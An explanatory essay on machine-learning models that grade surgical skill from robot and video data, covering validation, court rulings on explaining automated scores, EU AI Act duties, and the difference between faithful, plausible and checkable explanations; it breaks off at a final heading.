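# Checkable explanations for machine learning models that grade human performance from sensor data

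## How a model grades a performance from sensor data

Automated skill assessment uses machine learning to grade how well a person performs a practical task. Instruments or cameras record the performance, and a program grades the recording using patterns learned from earlier, already graded recordings. Most of the research is on surgery, but *One-shot skill assessment in high-stakes domains with limited data via meta learning* (Yanik, Schwaitzberg and colleagues, 2023) cites similar work in aviation and the defence industry, and other groups have scored Olympic sports in much the same way. The motive is largely to save experts' time, because a senior surgeon who assesses a trainee has to watch the trainee, or a video, and fill in a form. A second surgeon may well fill in the same form differently.

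A grading model is a program that grades human performance from sensor data. The candidate is the person whose performance it grades, the examiner is the human expert who grades the performance or reviews the model's grade, and the assessing body is the institution that issues the result and is responsible for it. A candidate who gets a low grade will want to know why. Some grading models now produce reasons along with their grades, but it is far from obvious how anyone outside the laboratory could check whether those reasons are true.

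### Four grasps of a needle

Before driving a curved needle through tissue, a surgeon has to grip it properly with the instrument, and beginners often need several attempts. The End-to-End Assessment of Suturing Expertise (EASE), a rubric (a set of written grading criteria), takes those attempts into account. Five expert surgeons and an educational psychologist broke robotic suturing down into sub-skills, and a panel of 16 surgical educators reviewed every item, according to *An Assessment Tool to Provide Targeted Feedback to Robotic Surgical Trainees*. The AUANews summary lists four parts of needle handling: the number of repositions, the hold ratio, the hold angle and the depth of the hold. For *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, medical students and surgical residents labelled videos on only the number of repositions, with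 fewer repositions indicating higher skill.

That criterion gives only a direction, so a rater also needs a threshold. Suppose three or more grasps of the needle count as low skill. A candidate's 30-second clip shows four grasps, and a grading model returns "low skill". Anyone with the clip can count the grasps and confirm that the grade agrees with the rubric, but watching the clip will not reveal whether the model's output depended on the grasps.

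### From recording to grade

Surgical robots make it easy to record a surgeon's movements. The surgeon moves two handles at the da Vinci robot's console, and two instrument arms follow them. Thirty times a second, the robot logs 19 numbers for each handle and each arm: three for position, nine for orientation, three for linear velocity, three for rotational velocity and one for the movement of the gripper. That makes 76 numbers per reading, so a 30-second clip becomes a table of 900 rows and 76 columns.

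Much of the research uses one public collection of such tables, JIGSAWS (the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set), produced by Johns Hopkins University and the robot's maker, Intuitive Surgical. Eight right-handed surgeons each performed three bench-top exercises (suturing, knot tying and needle passing) up to five times. Some of the data were corrupt. In *Motion analysis of the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set*, Lefor, Harada and colleagues (2020) count 39 usable trials of suturing, 36 of knot tying and 28 of needle passing. The dataset is tiny by machine learning standards, but 21 of the 50 studies in a systematic review, *Technical skill assessment in minimally invasive surgery using artificial intelligence*, relied on it.

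Without a robot, the sensor data has to come from a camera. Software can recover the instruments' positions by tracking them through the video, or a neural network can work from the images directly.

The table is too large to compare with other tables number by number, so the next step condenses it. Older systems compute features that a person has chosen. One is path length, the total distance that an instrument or handle travels:

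PL = Σ √(Δx² + Δy² + Δz²)

where Δx, Δy and Δz are the changes in position from one reading to the next and the sum runs over the whole recording. Time taken and the number of separate movements are others. Zia and Essa (2017), in *Automated Surgical Skill Assessment in RMIS Training*, tried less obvious features, among them approximate entropy, which measures how predictable a signal is, on the theory that experts move more smoothly and predictably than beginners. Their classifier then gave each new recording the grade of the most similar recording in its training data.

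A neural network finds its own features. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating surgical skills from kinematic data using convolutional neural networks*, built one that takes in all 76 measurements. Short filters, each covering three readings or a tenth of a second, slide along the recording and respond to local patterns of movement. The first layer of filters treats position, velocity and so on separately, the second combines them for each handle or arm, and the third combines everything. The network then averages each of the 32 final filter outputs over the length of the recording and computes a score for every possible grade c:

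z_c = Σ_k w_k,c · Ā_k

Ā_k is the average output of filter k, and w_k,c is a weight, set during training, for how far that filter counts towards grade c. A last formula, the softmax, turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The network converts scores of 2 for novice, 1 for intermediate and 0 for expert into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and classifies the performance as novice. The same weights also produce a class activation map, which shows the moments that contributed to the classification. Other models are regressors, which output a number on a scale instead of a category.

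People still have to decide what performance is good enough to pass. Yanik and colleagues used 2,055 trials of pattern cutting, an exercise in the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery programme, which doctors must complete before board certification in general surgery or in obstetrics and gynaecology. The programme's cut-off split the trials into 1,842 passes and 213 fails. For suturing, the same criterion left only three fails, too few to train on, so the researchers instead labelled residents' trials "novice" and practising surgeons' trials "expert". A model trained on the pattern-cutting labels therefore predicts whether a trial would pass, while one trained on the suturing labels predicts roughly whether the performer is a resident or a practising surgeon.

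### Where the labels come from

Builders train a grading model on recordings that each have a grade, called the label. They adjust the model's weights until its outputs come close to the labels. The model learns to predict whatever the labels measure, without a programmed definition of skill.

The better-regarded labels come from examiners. In the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), an expert watches the performance and rates several aspects of it from 1 to 5. JIGSAWS uses a modified version with six items: respect for tissue, suture and needle handling, time and motion, flow of operation, overall performance, and quality of the final product. The six ratings add up to the Global Rating Scale score, which runs from 6 to 30. *ReCAP* (Quarez, Modat and colleagues, 2024) describes OSATS as widely used, slow and subjective.

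An easier way to label a performance is by the performer's experience. In JIGSAWS, the eight surgeons also labeled themselves by their hours on the robot. Four were novices (under 10 hours), two were intermediates (10 to 100) and two were experts (over 100). Each surgeon's label is the same for every attempt, so a novice's best and worst attempts both count as "novice".

Lefor and colleagues found that the two kinds of label, experience and examiner's score, mostly disagree. In knot tying, the average score rose with experience, from 10.7 for novices to 17.1 for intermediates and 17.7 for experts. In suturing, the experts had the lowest average, 16.3, compared with 17.5 for novices and 25.1 for intermediates. The experts also scored lowest in needle passing, averaging 12.4 against the novices' 16.0, although with so few trials that difference could be chance. Hours at the console may be a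 poor guide to skill, or these two experts may have had little interest in bench-top exercises. Either way, a model that reproduced one label perfectly would often be wrong by the other.

Errors in the labels pass into the model by a simple route. Write the examiner's score as y = s + e, where s is the skill actually shown and e is the examiner's error. A regressor that minimises the squared gap between its outputs and the labels, as the one in Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' *Accurate and interpretable evaluation of surgical skills from kinematic data* (2019) does, moves towards the average label for recordings of a given kind x:

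mean(y | x) = mean(s | x) + mean(e | x)

If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the last term vanishes given enough recordings, though 39 trials are hardly enough. But if the examiner habitually marks down slow, careful work, the term remains however much data there is, and the model will mark down such work too. Testing will not reveal this bias, because the same examiner labeled the test data.

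### Known surgeons and new surgeons

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which recordings the researchers held back for the test. JIGSAWS has two standard ways to choose them. Leave-one-supertrial-out holds back one trial from every surgeon and trains on the rest, so each surgeon in the test also appears in the training data. Leave-one-user-out holds back all of one surgeon's trials, so the model is tested on a surgeon who is not in the training data. Zia and Essa tested the same features both ways, using self-declared experience as the label. The table shows the percentage of trials classified correctly with each set of features.

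| Features | Suturing, known surgeons | Suturing, new surgeon | Knot tying, known surgeons | Knot tying, new surgeon | Needle passing, known surgeons | Needle passing, new surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion texture | 99.7 | 35.3 | 99.6 | 32.3 | 99.9 | 57.1 |
| Frequency (cosine transform) | 100 | 64.7 | 99.7 | 54.8 | 99.9 | 35.7 |
| Frequency (Fourier transform) | 100 | 64.7 | 99.9 | 51.6 | 99.9 | 46.4 |
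| Approximate entropy | 100 | 88.2 | 99.9 | 77.4 | 100 | 85.7 |

A model that always answered "novice" would be right for 19 of the 39 suturing trials, or 49%. A model using the texture features is nearly perfect on surgeons in the training data, but its accuracy on new surgeons is below 49%.

In suturing, holding back one surgeon leaves about 34 trials for training, and holding back one trial per surgeon leaves about 31, so a shortage of training data, which Zia and Essa blame, does not explain the drop. Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) give a better explanation in *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment Using Dynamics-and-Uncertainty-Aware Tree-based Gaussian Process Classifier*. Since the experience label is fixed for each surgeon, a model that can recognise the surgeon, from tempo or from habits in handling the instruments, can give the right label without measuring skill. The surgeon's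 identity is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the grade in the training data but is not part of the skill. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar recording can easily use this shortcut, because that recording is probably by the same surgeon. New surgeons are also harder to grade for a reason that no method can remove, because when one of the two experts is held back, all the model's training data on experts comes from the other.

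In 2018 Ismail Fawaz and colleagues reported 100% accuracy on suturing and needle passing, and 92.1% on knot tying. All three figures come from tests on surgeons whose other trials were in the training data, and the paper gives no figures for new surgeons. Approximate entropy with a simple classifier had already reached 100% on suturing and needle passing.

Models that predict the examiner's score also perform worse on new surgeons. Zia and Essa's best combination of features reached an average rank correlation with the Global Rating Scale of 0.61 on known surgeons and 0.41 on new ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model and the examiner put the trials in the same order.

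The easier test is useful to a training programme that follows its own residents from month to month, because the programme wants to know how a model performs on people already in its training data. *Video-based formative and summative assessment of surgical tasks using deep learning* points out that leave-one-user-out does not measure this. The easier test does not suit a certifying examination, where the candidate is normally new to the model.

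Results on new surgeons have improved. The best of the twelve configurations that Rezaei and colleagues tried averages 96.9% over the three exercises, though it was tested on only eight surgeons. Several weaker configurations score exactly 75% or 87.5%, as would be expected if the model had misjudged every trial by two of the eight surgeons or by one. This explanation is an inference from the scores, but it shows how coarse the measure is.

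### Grading in 2026

Recent systems grade real operations as well as bench exercises. DeepSkill, from Zhujiang Hospital of Southern Medical University and the Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology, tracks the instruments in ordinary video of keyhole surgery. It computes their speed, acceleration, smoothness and coordination, and uses these to assign a skill level and a continuous score. Zhu (2026), in *研究人员推出智能手术技能评估系统*, an article for the newspaper China Science Daily, reports that the study appeared online in the journal *JAMA Surgery*, and that the scores agreed well with those of senior experts and separated skill levels better than residents and attending physicians could. The team also tested the system on HeiChole, a public set of videos from elsewhere. This is a harder test than any JIGSAWS offers, but the article doesn't give figures for the results.

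Deo, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025) built an automatic version of EASE, described in *AI-driven Automation of End-to-end Assessment of Suturing Expertise*. They trained models at the Cedars-Sinai medical centre on 80 videos of 24 stitches each. One of their best results was for the number of needle repositions, the criterion in the four-grasp example, with an area under the curve of 0.82. This means that, given one stitch that the human raters scored well and one that they scored badly, the model ranks the two correctly 82% of the time. The paper does not report whether the same surgeons appear in both the training and the test data.

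Frame-to-Outcome, also from Cedars-Sinai, uses surgical video to predict a patient's recovery and does not grade the surgeon. Cedars-Sinai announced it in *AI System Reads Surgical Videos to Predict Patient Recovery*. Li, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025) trained it on 294 videos of prostate removal by 23 surgeons at four centres, as described in *End to End AI System for Surgical Gesture Sequence Recognition*. It splits the operation into gestures of about two seconds, such as peeling or clipping, and uses their frequency, length and order to predict whether the patient will have recovered erectile function after a year. Its predictions were right 79% of the time, against 75% for predictions from gestures that people had marked by hand. With only 138 patients, the margins of error are wide and the two figures are statistically indistinguishable. Because the label is the patient's recovery,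 it does not depend on an examiner's subjective judgement, but it does reflect factors in the patient that the surgeon cannot control.

None of these papers reports that an assessing body passes or fails candidates on a model's grade. Yanik and colleagues come closest. They studied an exercise that already counts towards board certification, and they suggest that their model could support credentialing. Rezaei and colleagues describe the current trend as assisting expert supervisors, who still make the decision.

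## What makes a professional assessment decision justifiable

An assessing body that fails candidates on a model's grade will eventually have to defend a decision to one of them. A decision is justifiable if the body can give grounds for it that withstand an informed challenge. The candidate whose clip shows four grasps of the needle might say that the system made a mistake, perhaps by grading someone else's clip. She might accept the calculation but deny that the grade measures skill in handling a needle. Or she might accept that the grade measures this skill but object that half a minute of video is no basis for withholding a certificate.

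These complaints involve three separate questions: whether the system computed the score correctly, whether the score measures the construct (the ability the examiners want to measure), and whether the assessing body may use the score for this particular decision. Even if a program computed every candidate's path length to the millimetre, the body would still have to show that shorter paths go with better surgery and that the difference is large enough to justify failing someone.

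### The steps from a performance to a decision

Specialists in educational testing justify assessment decisions with a method that the measurement theorist Michael Kane set out at length in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). In Kane's view, validation means supporting a claim that someone bases on the scores, rather than validating the test in isolation. The assessing body lists the inferences that lead from the performance to the decision and looks for evidence for each one. For practical performances there are usually four: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and use. If any inference is unsound, the argument fails, however good the evidence for the others.

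Scoring turns a performance into a grade. It requires a sensible scoring rule that is applied correctly, and explanations are most useful at this step. An examiner can check a stated reason such as "four grasps" against the clip and the rubric. But an explanation shows how the model reached the grade only if it is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model computed.

Generalization leads from one performance to how the candidate would do over many similar ones, with other stitches and on other days. A clip is only a sample, and people vary from one attempt to the next. A common measure of the resulting reliability is

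G = σ²_c / (σ²_c + σ²_a / n)

where σ²_c is the variance between candidates, σ²_a is the variance between one candidate's attempts, and n is the number of attempts that the system grades. Suppose that attempts vary twice as much as candidates do. G is then 0.33 for a single clip and 0.83 for ten. A model that returns the same grade each time it processes the same clip does not raise G, because n counts the candidate's attempts. No explanation of a single grade can make up for a small n either, although it may reveal that the grade hung on one unlucky slip, which is a good reason to ask for another attempt.

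Extrapolation is the inference from performance in the exercise to performance in real work. In JIGSAWS the two experts had the lowest average score in suturing, so a body that wanted to infer operating skill from those bench scores would have to explain that result. It would also need evidence from following candidates into practice. A model's reasons can make the inference more believable if they concern tissue damage, which matters in an operating theatre, or less believable if they concern the position of a foam block, which does not, but they cannot replace the follow-up.

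The last inference, use, concerns pass marks, the harm done by wrong decisions, and the alternatives. An explanation of one grade helps little with a pass-or-fail decision. It is more useful in coaching, where a trainee can follow advice such as "use fewer grasps" and loses an afternoon if the grade is wrong.

Samuel Messick, whose chapter *Validity* (1989) influenced much of the later work in the field, described two ways in which a score can miss its construct. Construct underrepresentation means that the score leaves out part of the ability. A grade based only on needle repositions has this fault if the construct is needle handling, because EASE also covers the hold ratio, the angle and the depth. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ between candidates for reasons unconnected with the ability. If the sources of variation are unrelated to one another,

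Var(grade) = Var(construct) + Var(irrelevant) + Var(random)

Grading more clips per candidate reduces random error, but not error from irrelevant differences that persist across a candidate's clips. For instance, all eight JIGSAWS surgeons were right-handed, so a model trained on them might mark a left-handed surgeon down on every clip. An explanation can expose this kind of fault by showing an examiner that a grade depended on which hand held the needle. But an unfaithful explanation could hide such a cue or point to one that the model never used.

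### Secret scores in Houston

In Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017), a US federal court had to decide how much a public employer must tell professionals about the formula used to score them. The case concerned pupils' standardised test scores and involved no sensors or recordings of teaching, so it is evidence about the law, not about models that grade people from motion data.

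The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how, from 2011, a school district rated its teachers partly on a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress. The software company SAS calculated the scores with its EVAAS program, which compared the average growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. Each teacher was placed in one of five bands based on the score divided by its standard error. A teacher at −1.99 was "below" and a teacher at −2.01 "well below", though the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them. Pupils' performance made up half of the appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30% in 2014–15.

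In 2012 the district made low value-added scores grounds for not renewing a teacher's contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In each of the three school years to 2014, between 20% and 25% of those teachers left.

Nobody outside SAS could check a score. SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the scores, and it conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than the teachers did, but he also tried to reproduce the scores and failed. Even a proven mistake would not have been corrected promptly. The district told teachers that changing one person's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results.

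The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids a state to take a person's property without due process, and teachers under contract have a property interest in their jobs. Under earlier decisions of the regional appeals court, a public school that dismisses a teacher must give the cause in enough detail "to enable him to show any error that may exist". The judge, Stephen Smith, held that the record amply supported the teachers' claim that the district had not met this standard. He relied on a 1982 case, Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration, in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over traces of cocaine in urine samples that no longer existed when they wanted their own tests. Although the controllers could question the laboratory's director, the appeals court found the hearing unfair because they could not show that the laboratory had made a mistake without the samples.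 Smith thought the teachers had an even stronger case, because drug tests are routine, while researchers were still arguing over how to measure effective teaching.

The teachers lost their other claims. They argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of finding effective teachers, but the constitutional test is lenient enough to permit "blunt tools", and one of their own experts had agreed that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. Their claim that the system was too vague failed because they knew they could lose their jobs over a low score and had a general description of the method. They also claimed that supervisors violated equal protection by adjusting classroom ratings to match the scores, but the court could not see how this alleged practice classified people.

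Of the three questions, the teachers were entitled to check only whether their scores had been calculated correctly. In a footnote, the court defined accuracy as correct calculation by the vendor's own method, with the right data and properly working software, and it treated the measurement of effectiveness as a separate matter. The Constitution left the district almost free to decide whether the scores measured good teaching and whether anyone should lose a job over them. Under Kane's and Messick's standards, the district would have had to justify much more.

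The ruling is a narrow precedent. It came from one trial court, on the district's motion to end the case before trial, so the teachers had won only a chance to prove their claim. The claim also depended on the teachers already having jobs with a public employer. A candidate who fails a private board's examination would probably need another legal basis.

The district settled before trial in October 2017, agreeing to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop dismissing teachers based on "unverifiable" scores, as Loewus reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* (2017). It had already ended its contract with SAS. The American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement* states more exactly that the ban applies as long as a teacher is unable to test or challenge the score independently, so the district could still use a score that teachers could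 test.

A trained grading model with fixed weights is easier to verify than EVAAS in one important respect, because it grades each clip separately, whereas every Houston score depended on data about other teachers. An assessing body that keeps the clip, the exact version of the model and the software that prepares the data can run the model again in front of an independent expert. If the body deletes the clip, the candidate is in much the same position as the air traffic controllers. A successful rerun, however, shows only that the model returns "low skill" for this clip. The rerun would also succeed if the model had based that grade on the candidate's hospital, which it recognised from the background of the video.

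### A credit score that did not match its explanation

European law also gives people a right to reasons. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), C-203/22, from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

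Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and it disclosed a score that showed very good credit standing. But the refusal was based on a profile that classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court hearing the dispute saw clear signs that the company's information was factually wrong. It worried that if nobody could verify such information, any company could supply false information and the right would be useless.

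An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that the company disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also proposed that the company provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation fitted.

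The Court of Justice instead ruled in February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse its owner from explaining it. As for the mismatch, CK could use her right of access to obtain the profile on which the operator had acted. If the two results differed, the company had to explain the difference and how it had arrived at the result the operator used.

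An explanation of a grading model's decision must describe the calculation that actually produced it. A short, clear and helpful explanation can still fail this requirement by describing a different calculation. An assessing body would risk this if it graded candidates with a neural network and explained the grades with a simpler program that sometimes disagreed with the network.

The Court also suggested that national judges could find it sufficient to tell a person how far different data would have led to a different result. The candidate might learn that the model would have graded her "competent" if she had made two grasps instead of four. She would then know what to practise, and anyone with access to the model and a suitable clip could test the explanation. Such explanations are harder to produce from sensor data than from a credit file, where an agency can change one figure and leave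 the rest alone. Removing two grasps from a recording also changes the timing, the speeds and the path lengths, so it may be unclear which change altered the grade.

A company cannot refuse to explain a decision merely by calling its formula a trade secret. It must give the protected material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. In the Houston case, Smith had left SAS's trade secrets protected and held that the proper remedy was to overturn a policy of basing such decisions on them. Under the European approach, the decision can stand while the authority or court examines the secret.

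The Vienna court had asked whether the information CK received must be full enough for her to tell if it was accurate. The Court of Justice did not give her a general right to verify the explanation herself. It required the company to describe what it had actually done, and left authorities and courts to inspect protected material. EU law therefore requires a faithful explanation, but the person who receives it may have to rely on an official to find out whether it is faithful.

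These rights concern decisions based solely on automated processing, a phrase the Court has read broadly. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores and left the decisions to its customers. In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the customer draws strongly on it. The rule may therefore still cover an assessing body whose examiners sign every grade but nearly always accept the model's.

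### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems by their intended use. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 3 includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes in education and vocational training. Point 4 includes systems used to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, or to make decisions on promotion and dismissal.

In education, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) class a system as high-risk only if it contributes to summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification. Formative evaluation, which helps a learner to improve, is not high-risk on its own. A model that advises a resident after practice to grasp the needle fewer times would therefore fall outside point 3, unless its grade counted towards her final assessment. The European Commission's *Education and vocational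 training* gives the example of a learning assistant that reports on students' progress after each unit, which is high-risk because teachers also use the reports when they decide on final grades. A coaching tool for surgeons would also be high-risk if programme directors were meant to consult its scores at an annual review.

Residents are usually employees as well as learners. Point 4 has no express exception for coaching, so a tool that falls outside point 3 may still be high-risk because it evaluates workers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that under the draft guidelines, human involvement, such as putting an examiner in charge, does not affect the classification. The final guidelines may differ. Consultation closed in July 2026, and the Commission has until August 2027 to publish the final version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

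Article 13 requires the provider, who develops a high-risk system, to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The deployer is whoever uses the system, such as a hospital or an assessing body. The provider must also supply complete, correct and clear instructions. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, avoid trusting it too readily, and override it.

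The candidate's own right to an explanation comes from Article 86. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* reproduces an accompanying recital that refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, so a decision may not qualify if the examiner consulted the system's grade among much other evidence. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law, such as the GDPR, already provides the right.

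None of these three articles mentions a test of whether an explanation matches the model's computation. An assessing body might try to satisfy Article 86 with one sentence saying that the model graded the clip, an examiner confirmed the grade and the main reason was four grasps. A court could well read "meaningful" as the Court of Justice did in CK's case and require the stated reason to be the actual reason for the grade, but the wording of Article 86 leaves this open to interpretation.

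The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties in Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the Act's high-risk duties unless their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But this right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them do not apply until December 2027, so a candidate who invoked it before then would have an uncertain case.

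### Human examiners cannot prove their reasons either

These requirements may seem stricter than any we place on a senior surgeon acting as an examiner. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics of opaque algorithms often apply a double standard, because human decisions are opaque too. There is good evidence that they are. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson reported a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but when asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. An examiner who writes "too many grasps" may likewise be giving a reason that occurred to her after she had made her judgement.

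Assessing bodies have long had to live with this, and they do it by not depending on any one examiner's account of herself. Many use a second marker. If each examiner's error has variance σ² and the two errors have correlation ρ, the error in their average has variance

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

Suppose one examiner's typical error is 3 points on the 6-to-30 Global Rating Scale. Averaging two examiners' scores reduces it to 2.1 points if their errors are independent, and to 2.6 if their errors correlate at 0.5. Running the same model twice gives errors that correlate at 1, so averaging brings no improvement. A second model trained on the same examiners' labels may not help much either, because it can inherit the same errors.

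A model and a human make a better pair, provided the human grades the clip without seeing the model's output. The Houston teachers alleged that the district pressured supervisors to align their classroom ratings with the value-added scores. The district denied it, and the court found a genuine dispute of fact. If the allegation was true, the supervisors' ratings were no check on the scores.

Appeals go further, since a new examiner can watch the clip and replace the grade, so it no longer matters whether the first examiner gave her true reasons. Some candidates can also question the people who judged them. A Texas teacher facing dismissal may hear the evidence and cross-examine each adverse witness. An examiner questioned this way has to state how many grasps she counted, what limit the rubric sets, and whether she has passed other candidates who made four. She may still be rationalising,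 but the questioning will expose mistakes about the clip or the rubric. The Houston teachers had the right to cross-examine, but it was not enough, because no district official could explain a score that SAS's program had produced.

A model is in one way easier to test than a human examiner. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) points out that investigators can alter an algorithm's inputs and see how its output changes. An examiner shown two hundred versions of the same clip could not be expected to judge each one afresh. But this advantage depends on someone independent having access to the model. An undetected fault in a model also has larger consequences, because a harsh examiner marks down only the candidates she assesses, while a model with the same bias marks down everyone.

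The double-standard objection therefore succeeds against a demand that every model's reasons be proved before it is used. When an examiner can redo the grade from the clip, a blind regrade on appeal protects the candidate about as well as she is protected now, though it takes up some of the expert time the model was supposed to save. A regrade protects her less when the model relies on something no examiner can see, such as the approximate entropy of an instrument's rotation. If the examiner grades her "competent" and the model's output is "low skill", the model may have detected a real fault or only a pattern that identifies her hospital, and the assessing body cannot tell which without knowing what the model computed.

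## Faithful, plausible and checkable: three different properties

A reason such as "low skill, because the candidate grasped the needle four times" contains two claims: that the candidate grasped the needle four times, and that the model gave a low rating because of it. Watching the clip settles only the first. Being faithful (true of the model), plausible (convincing to people) and checkable (possible for someone to verify) are separate properties.

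### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define two properties that researchers often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. It is plausible if it convinces people, such as an expert examiner, whether or not the model worked that way. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing reason that the model never used.

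Asking surgeons to rate explanations measures only plausibility. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and become more accurate, even though none of the highlights reflected how the classifier reached its answer.

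Tests of faithfulness therefore need some other basis, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests then in use. The first is that two models give the same outputs only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. The second is that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, so two nearly identical clips with the same grade should get nearly the same explanation. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, which is the rationale for deletion tests.

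Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse these assumptions, and the one about identical outputs looks doubtful for grading models. Suppose all the low-skill clips in a dataset show three or more grasps and come from one hospital, which supplied no other clips. A model that counts grasps and a model that recognises the hospital could then give every clip the same grade for different reasons.

They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the calculation, so there will always be some input for which it misleads. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. An assessing body might find that its explanations are faithful enough for needle handling but not for knot tying, and issue them only for needle handling.

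### Who can check what

An explanation is checkable if a named person can show it to be true or false with the access, time and skill they have. An assessing body that calls an explanation checkable has to say who would check it, what access that person has, how much time and skill the check takes, and what finding would show the explanation to be false. "The model considered your overall technique" fails the last requirement because it is hard to imagine a finding that would contradict it.

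The candidate can check the claim that her clip shows four grasps by watching the clip, which takes half a minute. If she counts two, the claim is false. Checking the claim that the grasps lowered her grade takes an expert with a working copy of the model, a set of altered recordings and perhaps several days. It would be evidence against this claim if the model's score for "low skill" stayed the same however many grasps the recordings contained.

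The table shows three explanations that an assessing body might send with the same grade. The models behind them are invented.

| Explanation | What the model used | Plausible? | Faithful? | What the candidate can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Her needle handling was hesitant" | The background of the video, which identifies her hospital | Yes | No | Nothing, because "hesitant" has no agreed measure and she has no access to the model |
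| Every weight in the network, with the clip's 68,400 measurements | Those weights and measurements | No | Yes | Nothing in practice, though an engineer could rerun the calculation |
| "Four grasps of the needle" | The speed of the left-hand instrument | Yes | No | The number of grasps, but not whether the model used it |

The "four grasps" explanation is the most likely to mislead a careful candidate. She counts four grasps and concludes that the explanation is true, but her count doesn't show whether the model used the number of grasps to grade her. If the model penalises a slow left hand instead, she could practise until she needs only two grasps and still get the same grade.

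Candidates might hope to do better by pooling their results. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied how far this can work when the owner discloses only decisions and explanations. They treat the explanation of a case x as a simple rule g, together with a region R of similar cases in which g is supposed to match the model f. The rule's error is the share of cases in the region for which the two disagree:

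error(x) = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R ]

An outsider can estimate this error only from other cases that fall inside the region. If the smallest region contains a share λ of all cases, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. The regions can be very small. For one artificial dataset, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that a linear rule must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of measurements per case. With 20 measurements, that is fewer than one case in a billion, and a single reading from the da Vinci robot has 76 measurements.

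These are worst-case results. Some explanations of models that use tables with only a few columns can still be audited, and the proofs do not cover Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a model's output among its inputs. But a few hundred candidates comparing their letters can't rely on catching a false explanation of a model that works from raw sensor data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model. They also warn that a rule may match the model closely and still mislead in some other way.

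### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

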